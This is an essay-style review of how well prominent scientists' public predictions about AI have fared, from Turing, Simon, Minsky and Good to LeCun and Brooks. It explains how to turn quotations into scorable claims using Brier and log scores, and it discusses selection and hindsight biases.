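# The track record of prominent scientists' public predictions about AI, and how to weight them

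## How a scientist's prediction about AI can be right or wrong

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly predicted since 1950 what machines would soon do and what they would never do. Journalists, governments and professional forecasters still treat these statements as evidence, especially when the speaker has won major prizes. Enough time has passed, and AI has changed enough, to check many of these predictions.

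Scientists have both overestimated and underestimated AI. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Herbert Simon had delivered the text as a banquet address in November 1957, so the deadline was late 1967. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, underestimated what a machine could learn from text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* episode of January 2022, he argued that infants learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and concluded that a machine trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models, the programs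 behind today's chatbots, now easily answer questions about such situations.

The record contains both kinds of error, which raises three questions. How good is the record overall? Do eminent scientists predict AI better than other informed people? How much should other people adjust their estimates when one scientist makes a forecast or publicly changes their mind?

An eminent scientist is a researcher whose standing rests on scientific work, as shown by a major prize, a founding result or a very high citation count, even if that person now runs a company. A scientist's standing can change after a prediction. Simon shared the Turing Award with Allen Newell in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, so he had won neither when he spoke in 1957. A public prediction is a statement about the future of AI that a named person chose to make in print, in a talk or in an interview. Anonymous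 survey answers don't meet that definition, but they are a useful comparison.

As of December 2026, events have settled many of the old predictions. Computers have long outplayed people at chess, and language models hold conversations and write working software. In mathematics the change came within months. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists an AI disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture in May and OpenAI's proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, in September. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, each solving a well-known open problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is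 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

AI has progressed more slowly at physical work. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, with remote staff who can intervene, but robots that help frail people wash or get out of bed do not yet work reliably, even in demonstrations. Predictions about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, have not yet been settled.

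People can dispute a question even after it seems settled. De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the Riemann result a "proof" because they think a proof should give people insight. Forecasters guard against such disputes through resolution, which means deciding whether a predicted event has happened by a rule stated in advance. Under a rule that requires a computer-checked proof, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who instead wants an argument mathematicians can follow and learn from has to say so beforehand.

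### The forms a prediction takes

Simon's chess prediction is the easiest kind to check because it names an event and a date. If the event happens late, the size of the error still matters, since a forecast that is off by two years is much better than one that is off by thirty.

Other predictions set only a "not before" date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public list of these since 2018, which he reviews in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would arrive no earlier than 2028. In 2026 he marked the prediction correct ahead of time, adding that the real date was "much, much further away" and that he had been far too optimistic about research funding. The mark is fair but easy to earn, because only an early arrival can make a "not before" prediction wrong. A forecaster can be marked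 correct even with a date that is decades too soon. Brooks sometimes adds a "by" date, which makes the claim riskier. He expected some major city to bar human drivers from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. He now considers the 2027 date safe and thinks the 2031 date will probably prove wrong.

Predictions that something will "never" happen are even harder to score. LeCun says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." A human-level system trained only on text would refute this, but no length of time without one would confirm it. Developers now also train many systems on images and sound, so human-level AI could arrive without testing his claim, which is about training on text alone. Brooks gives his own "never" predictions a deadline by writing "not in my lifetime", which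 he defines as not before 2050.

Forecasters use probabilities to say how sure they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81%, and another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one of the problems in 2026. Neither group had ruled this out, so their forecasts can't be classed simply as right or wrong.

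Finally, some predictions give a direction without a date. In the 1957 lecture, Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". That prediction looks better today than it did in 1967, but it had no deadline by which it could be proved wrong. A prediction with a date can still be hard to judge if its terms are vague. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) cites a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else would count.

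### Capability and deployment

Two predictions about the same technology can be about different events. A capability forecast is about what an AI system will be able to do in a test or demonstration, while a deployment forecast is about whether companies will sell AI as a product, use it at scale or replace workers with it. Simon's chess prediction was a capability forecast, because one machine playing one match could settle it.

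Brooks lists separate dates for demonstrations and products. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he gave 2026 as the earliest year for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. A journalist who quoted any one of those years as the date Brooks expects home robots would misreport him.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish more finely between when a capability first exists, when products use it and when it measurably affects society. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

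In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put a 50% chance on achieving by 2047 "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines that outperform humans at every task. The median year for the full automation of labor was 2116. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect a belief that employers adopt technology slowly. But Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the effects of question wording, and it is hard to see why employers would take seven decades to adopt machines that outperform people at every task. The gap is therefore poor evidence about how long deployment takes.

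There is no fixed historical delay to use instead. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that software typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over 50 years of use at scale to reshape the economy. He heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, yet in 2026, he writes, Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Sarma and colleagues add that productivity rose across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

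Some AI technologies have spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. LeCun recalled in an interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that nearly every mobile speech-recognition system used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers to show the benefit. Phone makers already had a speech product and only had to replace one component with a better one, whereas a taxi company needs vehicles, permits and support staff in every city. The delay seems to depend heavily on how much has to change besides the software, so Brooks's 20-year rule is doubtful for AI that people use through a website.

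A scientist who understands neural networks is better placed to predict what an AI system will be able to do than how widely it will be used, because deployment also depends on prices, regulation and employers' habits. A good record of predicting capabilities therefore does not guarantee a good record of predicting deployment.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, for example "70% that this happens by 2030", and the event must be one whose outcome can be clearly checked. The number lets readers judge the forecaster's confidence as well as the direction of the prediction. Muehlhauser points out that having half of one's predictions come true is a poor result for a forecaster who was 90% sure of each, but a respectable one for a forecaster who was 50% sure. He found that long-range forecasts rarely include such numbers.

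A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but most scientists have made only a handful of public predictions about AI.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second scores 0.6² = 0.36. If it happens, the first scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the second scores 0.4² = 0.16.

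The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so a score closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, the same two people score as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, event fails | Brier, event happens | Log, event fails | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
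| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The two scores differ most in how they treat near-certain forecasts. If the first person had said 99% and the event had failed to happen, the Brier score would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score would double from −2.30 to −4.61. A failed forecast of 100% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, and so does a literal "never", a probability of zero, if the event happens. Few people who say "never" in an interview mean exactly zero, which is one reason to be careful about converting their words into probabilities.

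Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The formula also shows that one outcome is weak evidence about which of the two people above made the better forecast. If the true probability was 75%, each was off by 15 points and had an expected score of 0.21. Over many such events, the bolder person gets the better average score only if more than three-quarters of them happen.

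On the Millennium Prize question, the experts who said 81% score about 0.04 and those who said 30% score 0.49. The gap is large, but it comes from one event, and someone who consistently overrates AI would also have scored well on it.

Predictions also differ in difficulty, which makes track records harder to compare. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50% to coin flips. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. A calibrated forecaster would expect that result if "high confidence" meant about 94%. It is hard to tell how much skill this took without a stated probability, an outside judge and rival forecasts on the same questions. Marcus doubted that many people would still dispute the first prediction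 in his next round, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Rival forecasts are often aggregates, which combine many people's answers into one probability or date, for instance by taking the average or median. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues caution that the platform's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Combining answers cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that people share. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that one week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in 2035.

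## Turning a famous quotation into a claim that can be scored

The best-known predictions about AI usually circulate as single sentences, without the paragraph around them. To score one, a reader first has to establish what the speaker said and meant. The order of the work matters, because someone who already knows the outcome can easily choose a reading that fits it. The procedure has seven steps:

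1. Find the original text.
2. Read the passage around it, and note any conditions, jokes and hypothetical examples.
3. Write down the event and the date, counting from when the person spoke.
4. Choose a resolution rule that a stranger could apply, if possible before looking up what happened.
5. Write down the speaker's probability. If there is none, choose a range that the wording allows.
6. Calculate the score at both ends of that range.
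7. Record what remains uncertain, including whether the person said it at all.

Tracing a quotation to its source can change the claim to be scored. A writer in *American Heritage* (2001) quotes Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, as predicting that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." In a similar line in *Life* magazine in 1970, Minsky said that if computers ever took control, then with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets." If the later line comes from the 1970 one, somebody dropped the condition and added a deadline.

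### Minsky in *Life* magazine, 1970

The same *Life* article, about a wheeled robot called Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), is the source of one of the most quoted failed predictions about AI. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) reports that Minsky told its author, the journalist Brad Darrach, "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level it would be a genius. Taken at face value, the claim is easy to score. The article appeared in November 1970, so the machine was due by November 1978, and nobody had built one by then.

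Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence in a study of early AI forecasts. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter against the article. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, describes a long rebuttal. She also quotes Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, who said that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

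The article has other errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Those mistakes show carelessness, which is weak evidence that he invented a quotation. His account of the robot is more troubling. He describes hurrying after Shakey as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looking into one room after another. At that speed it would have covered a kilometre in under ten minutes, but it probably never travelled that far in its working life, according to *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017). Nilsson (2010), who helped build the robot, recalls that its "rooms" had walls low enough for the researchers to see over.

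Raphael said that Darrach saw no demonstration, because the team was changing computers during his visit. Kuipers and colleagues confirm that SRI replaced the robot's computer in 1970 and then rewrote much of its software. SRI's own film showed Shakey moving objects so that it could go up a ramp, so the task in the article was real, and Darrach may have written the scene from the film. If he described a demonstration he did not see, his article is weak evidence for the exact words of a conversation.

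The evidence on Minsky's side has gaps too. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal letter, so its wording is unknown. In an interview in a 1997 book, Minsky said the quotation was "made up" and that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser could find no such remark by McCarthy from before 1977, and no sign of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. By then the field had been through years of disappointment, and Minsky may have misremembered a later, more cautious view as the one he held in 1970. The same doubt applies to an interview for Web of Stories, in which he recalled telling the makers of the film *2001* in the 1960s that by 2001 computers would speak clearly but would not understand much of what they said.

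Minsky could also have said something like the quotation without meaning it. Before the journalist John Horgan interviewed him in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's warned about his "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised using a remark only if Minsky said three times that he meant it (Horgan 2026, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*).

Minsky's denial at the time deserves more weight than the later memories, because the deadline was still years away and he had no failed forecast to explain. It is therefore most reasonable to record the quotation as "disputed" and calculate any average for Minsky both with and without it. Nobody disputes that he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so a grader should start with that forecast.

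### A date without a probability

Even if Darrach quoted Minsky accurately, the quotation contains no probability, so the grader has to supply one. The table shows how much the score depends on that choice.

| Assumed chance of meeting the date | Brier, date missed | Brier, date met | Log, date missed | Log, date met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the date is a median) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
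| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |

"Three to eight years" is a range, so the scorer must also choose how much probability it leaves for a later arrival. If Minsky meant that the machine had a 90% chance of arriving by 1978, the eighth year, he scores 0.81. If he meant that it had a 50% chance of arriving within the range and a 25% chance each of arriving earlier or later, he gave 75% to an arrival by 1978 and scores 0.56.

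Treating a date as a median gives good and poor forecasters the same score, although it seems the most cautious option. If one person meets nine deadlines out of ten and another meets five, their Brier scores average 0.09 and 0.41 when each deadline is assigned a 90% probability. At 50%, both average 0.25.

A grader who reads a date as a median should measure how far off it was. Simon allowed ten years for his chess forecast and it took about forty, so he was wrong by a factor of four. The ratio is often more informative than the number of years, since being five years late means more for a one-year forecast than for a fifty-year one. The error in the *Life* quotation is still growing, because no machine can yet do all the physical and mental things on Darrach's list as an average person can. So far 56 years have passed, seven times the quotation's eight-year upper limit.

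None of these conventions is correct in every case. A grader must apply the same one to every scientist. If two scientists swap ranks when the assumed probability changes from 70% to 90%, the evidence does not support ranking one above the other.

### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

The wording of Simon's most quoted sentence about AI is well established, but its meaning is disputed. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Taken on its own, this is a prediction of human-level AI, including robots, by 1980. The *American Heritage* writer gives the deadline as 1985, perhaps because Simon's essay looked ahead to that year.

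Simon was answering whether machines would manage corporations, and in the passage around the sentence he predicted which jobs people would still have. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people end up in the work where machines beat them by the smallest margin, even if machines are better at everything. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's example, in which computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. The share of workers who are bookkeepers would then fall, and the share who are stenographers would rise. The numbers were invented, so the example should not count as a forecast about stenographers.

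Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it less clear that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many areas. That is a weak argument, because people would keep a comparative advantage even if machines could do every job better. Simon also began the famous sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically", which separates his capability forecast from the deployment forecast around it.

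Other parts of the essay support the bolder reading. Langlois quotes Simon as expecting, in much less than 25 years, the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". Simon also wrote of matching the brain's ability to solve problems that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". He thought replacing human eyes, hands and legs was much further off, which seems to conflict with "any work" by 1980, although he could have meant twenty years rather than ten. A defender could say that Simon imagined a different machine for each job and not one general intelligence, but nobody had managed that smaller achievement by 1980 either.

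The result depends on which of Simon's claims the grader scores:

| Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can match the brain at solving problems | 1970 | Wrong |
| Machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | Wrong, and still wrong for much physical work in 2026 |
| Machines can fill every human role in an organization | Well before 1985 | Wrong |
| People move towards personal service, design and maintaining automated systems | About 1985 | Broadly right, but vague |
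| Machines master thinking before seeing, handling and walking | None | Right so far |

Simon gave no probabilities, but his wording suggests some. He would be surprised if the 1970 claim did not come true, so he must have thought it more likely than not, and the date can't be read as his median estimate. A range of 80% to 95% seems fair, which gives a Brier score between 0.64 and 0.90. For the claim about "any work" by 1980, he used the unqualified phrase "will be capable", and the lower end of the range could reasonably be 70%, for a score of 0.49.

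Langlois, an economist, wrote in 2002 that the essay's predictions about work "hold up remarkably well". He has a point about the growth of service jobs, but he already knew the outcome, and Simon gave no numbers that could have proved him wrong. A forecaster who simply extended the employment trends of the 1950s might have done as well. A fair record includes both Simon's forecast about jobs and his forecast about technology, because an admirer could quote only the first and a critic only the second, and each quotation would be accurate.

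The person who made a prediction is no better placed than anyone else to choose the rule for scoring it afterwards. According to Langlois, Simon said in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess.

### "Not before" dates, open dates and no dates

A "not before" claim is most likely to come true when the date is near or the event is unlikely. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it doesn't happen within T years is 0.95 to the power T, which is 77% for five years, 60% for ten and 21% for thirty. These probabilities make a useful baseline because calculating them requires only the 5% figure. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the event won't happen, and is right, gets a Brier score of 0.01 over any of these periods. The baseline gets 0.05 over five years and 0.62 over thirty, so the forecaster has shown almost no skill in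 the first case and a good deal in the second. Counting correct predictions, on Brooks's list for example, therefore reveals little until someone estimates how likely each one was to come true.

A claim usually has to stay open until its date, but a "by 2040" claim can be settled early if it comes true, and a "not before 2040" claim can be settled early if it fails. A grader who scores only settled claims before 2040 will therefore find that every "by 2040" claim succeeded and every "not before 2040" claim failed. The optimists will look excellent even if most of their predictions later turn out wrong. Scoring the survey question about Millennium Prize Problems now creates this bias, because AI settled it fourteen years early while questions on which nothing has happened remain open. A grader can correct for this by comparing people only on claims whose dates have passed, or by showing the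 open claims beside the settled ones.

A claim with no date can't fail. At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A grader can record the direction such a claim predicts and say whether events have moved that way, but shouldn't invent a deadline and score the claim against it.

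### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Professional forecasting exercises have many of the same problems as remarks to journalists. In his 2019 review of forecasts of ten or more years, Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why he learned little from their record. The most familiar is vague wording. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet fits that description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

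Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. When researchers working for Muehlhauser tried to check it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. Forecasters who indicated their confidence usually used words such as "possibly", which people take to mean very different probabilities.

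Muehlhauser's fourth reason, the lack of a baseline, is the hardest to fix for famous scientists' predictions. He suggests comparing a forecast with a simple poll of educated people from the same time, or with a straight-line extrapolation, but nobody took such a poll for most old claims about AI. The *Life* quotation is a partial exception, because an anonymous 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within twenty years. Treated as a probability, that share is a generous estimate of the chance of success by 1978, yet it scores 0.07, much better than the 0.81 for a confident reading of the quotation.

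He gives three other reasons. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because even the sponsors of the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check the forecasts. Almost no study was designed to show why one method did better than another. And it is uncertain how far results from one kind of question carry over to another. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large modern tournament, looked only one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about twenty-year forecasts.

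A scientist speaking to a reporter has even less reason to be careful, because an exciting forecast attracts attention immediately, while people discover the error decades later, and only if someone checks.

### Which predictions people remember

The record is also skewed before any scoring begins, because people quote forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or uncannily right and forget the dull ones. Suppose a group of scientists makes 100 predictions and half come true. If later writers repeat 20 of the 50 misses and only 2 of the 50 hits, 91% of the repeated predictions are wrong. A reader who scored all 22 correctly would still badly underestimate the group's accuracy.

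Some lists openly include only failed predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains six predictions made between 1970 and 2025, all chosen because they missed. It shows that prominent people sometimes get dates wrong, but not how often. Muehlhauser observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who doubt it list a few that failed badly.

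Selection starts with which predictions get written down. Most early papers on AI gave no estimate of how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did write in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. His judgment was sound, but a prediction that cautious is unlikely to make headlines.

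Repetition then makes a doubtful quotation look well established. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Darrach's article as its example of the view that AI is just around the corner. That describes the article fairly, but readers who follow the citation will find the quotation with no sign that it is disputed. The blog post *This week in The History of AI* repeats the quotation as fact and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". However often the quotation is repeated, it should count as one piece of evidence, because every repetition depends on what Darrach wrote in 1970.

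Hindsight also distorts the grading, because people who know how events turned out tend to think that the outcome was inevitable and that everyone should have seen it coming. *AI prediction case study 1* describes this bias as "very strong and misleading". Simon made his forecast in 1960, before decades of failed attempts to build a thinking machine, so it was less obviously foolish then than it looks now. His score still depends only on what he said and what happened, but a low score is weaker evidence of poor judgment if a sensible person who knew what was known in 1960 might have made a similar mistake.

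The best protection is to choose the sample before looking at the results, for example by scoring every prediction in a lecture or in one scientist's publications over ten years. For Simon and Newell's 1957 lecture, that means scoring the forecasts few people remember along with the one about chess.

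## The founders' predictions, 1950 to 1973

### Turing and the imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first precise predictions about AI in 1950. He described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine therefore has to fool people only 30% of the time, a much lower bar than in popular accounts of the "Turing test", where nobody can tell the two apart.

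No program is known to have met that standard by 2000. In 2014 a third of the judges at a London contest mistook a chatbot for a person after five-minute conversations, but its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused many of its mistakes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, produced better evidence. In their 2024 experiment, people who talked with one partner for five minutes judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Their 2025 experiment was closer to Turing's game because each interrogator questioned a person and a machine together. Interrogators picked a later model, GPT-4.5, as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a humanlike persona.

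Interrogators in the 2025 experiment also judged ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to be the human 23% of the time. Turing's threshold was only seven points higher, so the date when machines first crossed it depends heavily on who the interrogators are. His prediction was 14 years early if that date was 2014, and 24 years early if it was 2024. He was looking fifty years ahead, so the actual wait was 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as he predicted, a good result by the standards of the time.

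Turing was less accurate about the hardware required. He expected about a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) to be enough, and thought computers probably didn't need to become any faster. Ordinary computers had that much storage before 2000. But Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the models that did well in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times Turing's figure.

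Turing calculated that sixty programmers could write a billion digits of program by hand in fifty years. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested building a simple machine that could learn and teaching it like a child. He added that its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it. Developers eventually met his standard with programs that learn, and they often don't know what is going on inside them either. Turing also admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments" for his forecast.

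Turing made a second prediction that people quote less often. He thought that by the end of the century anyone would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but many people would still dispute the idea in 2026.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Chess was one of four ten-year predictions in Simon and Newell's 1957 lecture. The other three were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon and Newell based all four on a few early successes. In the lecture, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, they mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon told the audience that successful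 examples were "still very few".

The chess prediction rested on especially thin evidence. The program that Simon and Newell wrote with their colleague Cliff Shaw had never entered a tournament, and Simon conceded that a ten-year-old had beaten it, though "a pretty bright one" (Stewart 1994, *Omni Interview*). Hans Berliner, a chess expert who later had Simon on his thesis committee at Carnegie Mellon, recalled laughing at the forecast because he had read about the program and saw nothing close to master-level play (Chessprogramming wiki, *Herbert Simon*).

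In 1994, Simon also told Stewart that a computer champion would take 40 years instead of 10. This new forecast pointed to 1997, the year Deep Blue won, but predicting chess three years ahead was far easier than predicting it ten years ahead, as Simon had in 1957. 1997 is the fair date for a computer becoming champion. Deep Blue won a match and never held the title, but the original prediction made an exception for rules that barred computers.

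The prediction about a theorem is the easiest to check of the three that Simon counted as successes. In the mid-1950s he, Newell and Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Those theorems were already known, and Simon did not name a new one in the interview.

A better candidate came on October 10, 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that a program called EQP solved a problem about the basic equations of logic that had resisted mathematicians since the 1930s. The search took about eight days. People had done part of the work, since the researcher Steve Winker had already shown that proving either of two simpler conditions would be enough, and EQP proved one of them. It is also doubtful that the theorem was "important". Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections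 and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. A grader who reads "important" strictly would not count the prediction as fulfilled until AI solved famous problems in 2026. One who also requires the computer to "discover" the theorem might object even then, because people had posed the questions.

As evidence for the music prediction, Simon cited two pieces composed on a computer at the University of Illinois. He had played recordings to several professional musicians without identifying the composer, and they found the music "aesthetically interesting". But he chose the listeners himself, and he had predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in such music, which is a higher standard. He had already reported in the 1957 lecture that a competent judge found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically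 interesting, so by that standard the prediction had come true before he made it.

In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the psychology prediction, which many quotations cut short. Theories would take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The second half makes the prediction easier to meet, but psychologists were slow to accept even this weaker version. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies might have been expected to adopt the idea early, but as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking on its computer. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, and staff spent 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. Simon's own department was also reluctant. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached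 their laboratories in the late 1970s, and most of their theories never became programs. Gobet (2001) writes in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Simon was disappointed late in life to see other approaches overtaking his kind of psychology.

As originally worded, none of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. If Simon was 80% sure of each, his average Brier score is 0.64. By his own grading, three came true and the average falls to 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time.

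Simon stood by the predictions for the rest of his life. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position. Berliner remembered Simon giving a different defence, that science needs such predictions because they "galvanized the field" towards important goals. That may be a good reason to make a bold prediction, but it makes the prediction weaker evidence of what the scientist expects.

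### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published at least four forecasts of very advanced AI. Muehlhauser collected them:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build it within a century, which he thought more likely than not.
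- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for a machine that could learn how it was made and design a better one. He put the cost at between about $50 million and $5 billion.
- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- In 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

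AI systems now solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before, but none far surpasses clever people at every intellectual activity. All of Good's dates for the ultraintelligent machine have passed without one. His 1965 wording is consistent with a probability between about 51% and 75%, which gives a Brier score between 0.26 and 0.56.

Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date for the machine from 1979 to 1994, so it went from 20 years away to 24. He revised in the right direction, but by too little. Unlike most of his contemporaries, he gave ranges, which makes his errors easy to measure. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) gives the arrival only as "within a few decades", which would be much harder to score on its own.

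Good was more accurate about how such a machine would work. In 1965 he argued that it would have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many operations at once, and would probably include a very large artificial neural network. This describes the most capable systems of 2026 fairly well.

### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing it happen. His use of "may" makes it hard to call him wrong, since a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance can fairly say that it may happen. If he meant 30%, his Brier score is 0.09, and if he meant 70%, it is 0.49 (lower is better).

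Minsky's 1967 forecast was bolder. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers of the 1990s could play superb chess but could not hold a sensible conversation or describe a photograph. The forecast looks much better in the mid-2020s, when language models write software, pass professional exams and prove theorems. A generous grader could call it about thirty years late, or wrong by a factor of two. On that reading, Minsky's record is better than his reputation, which rests largely on the disputed quotation in *Life*.

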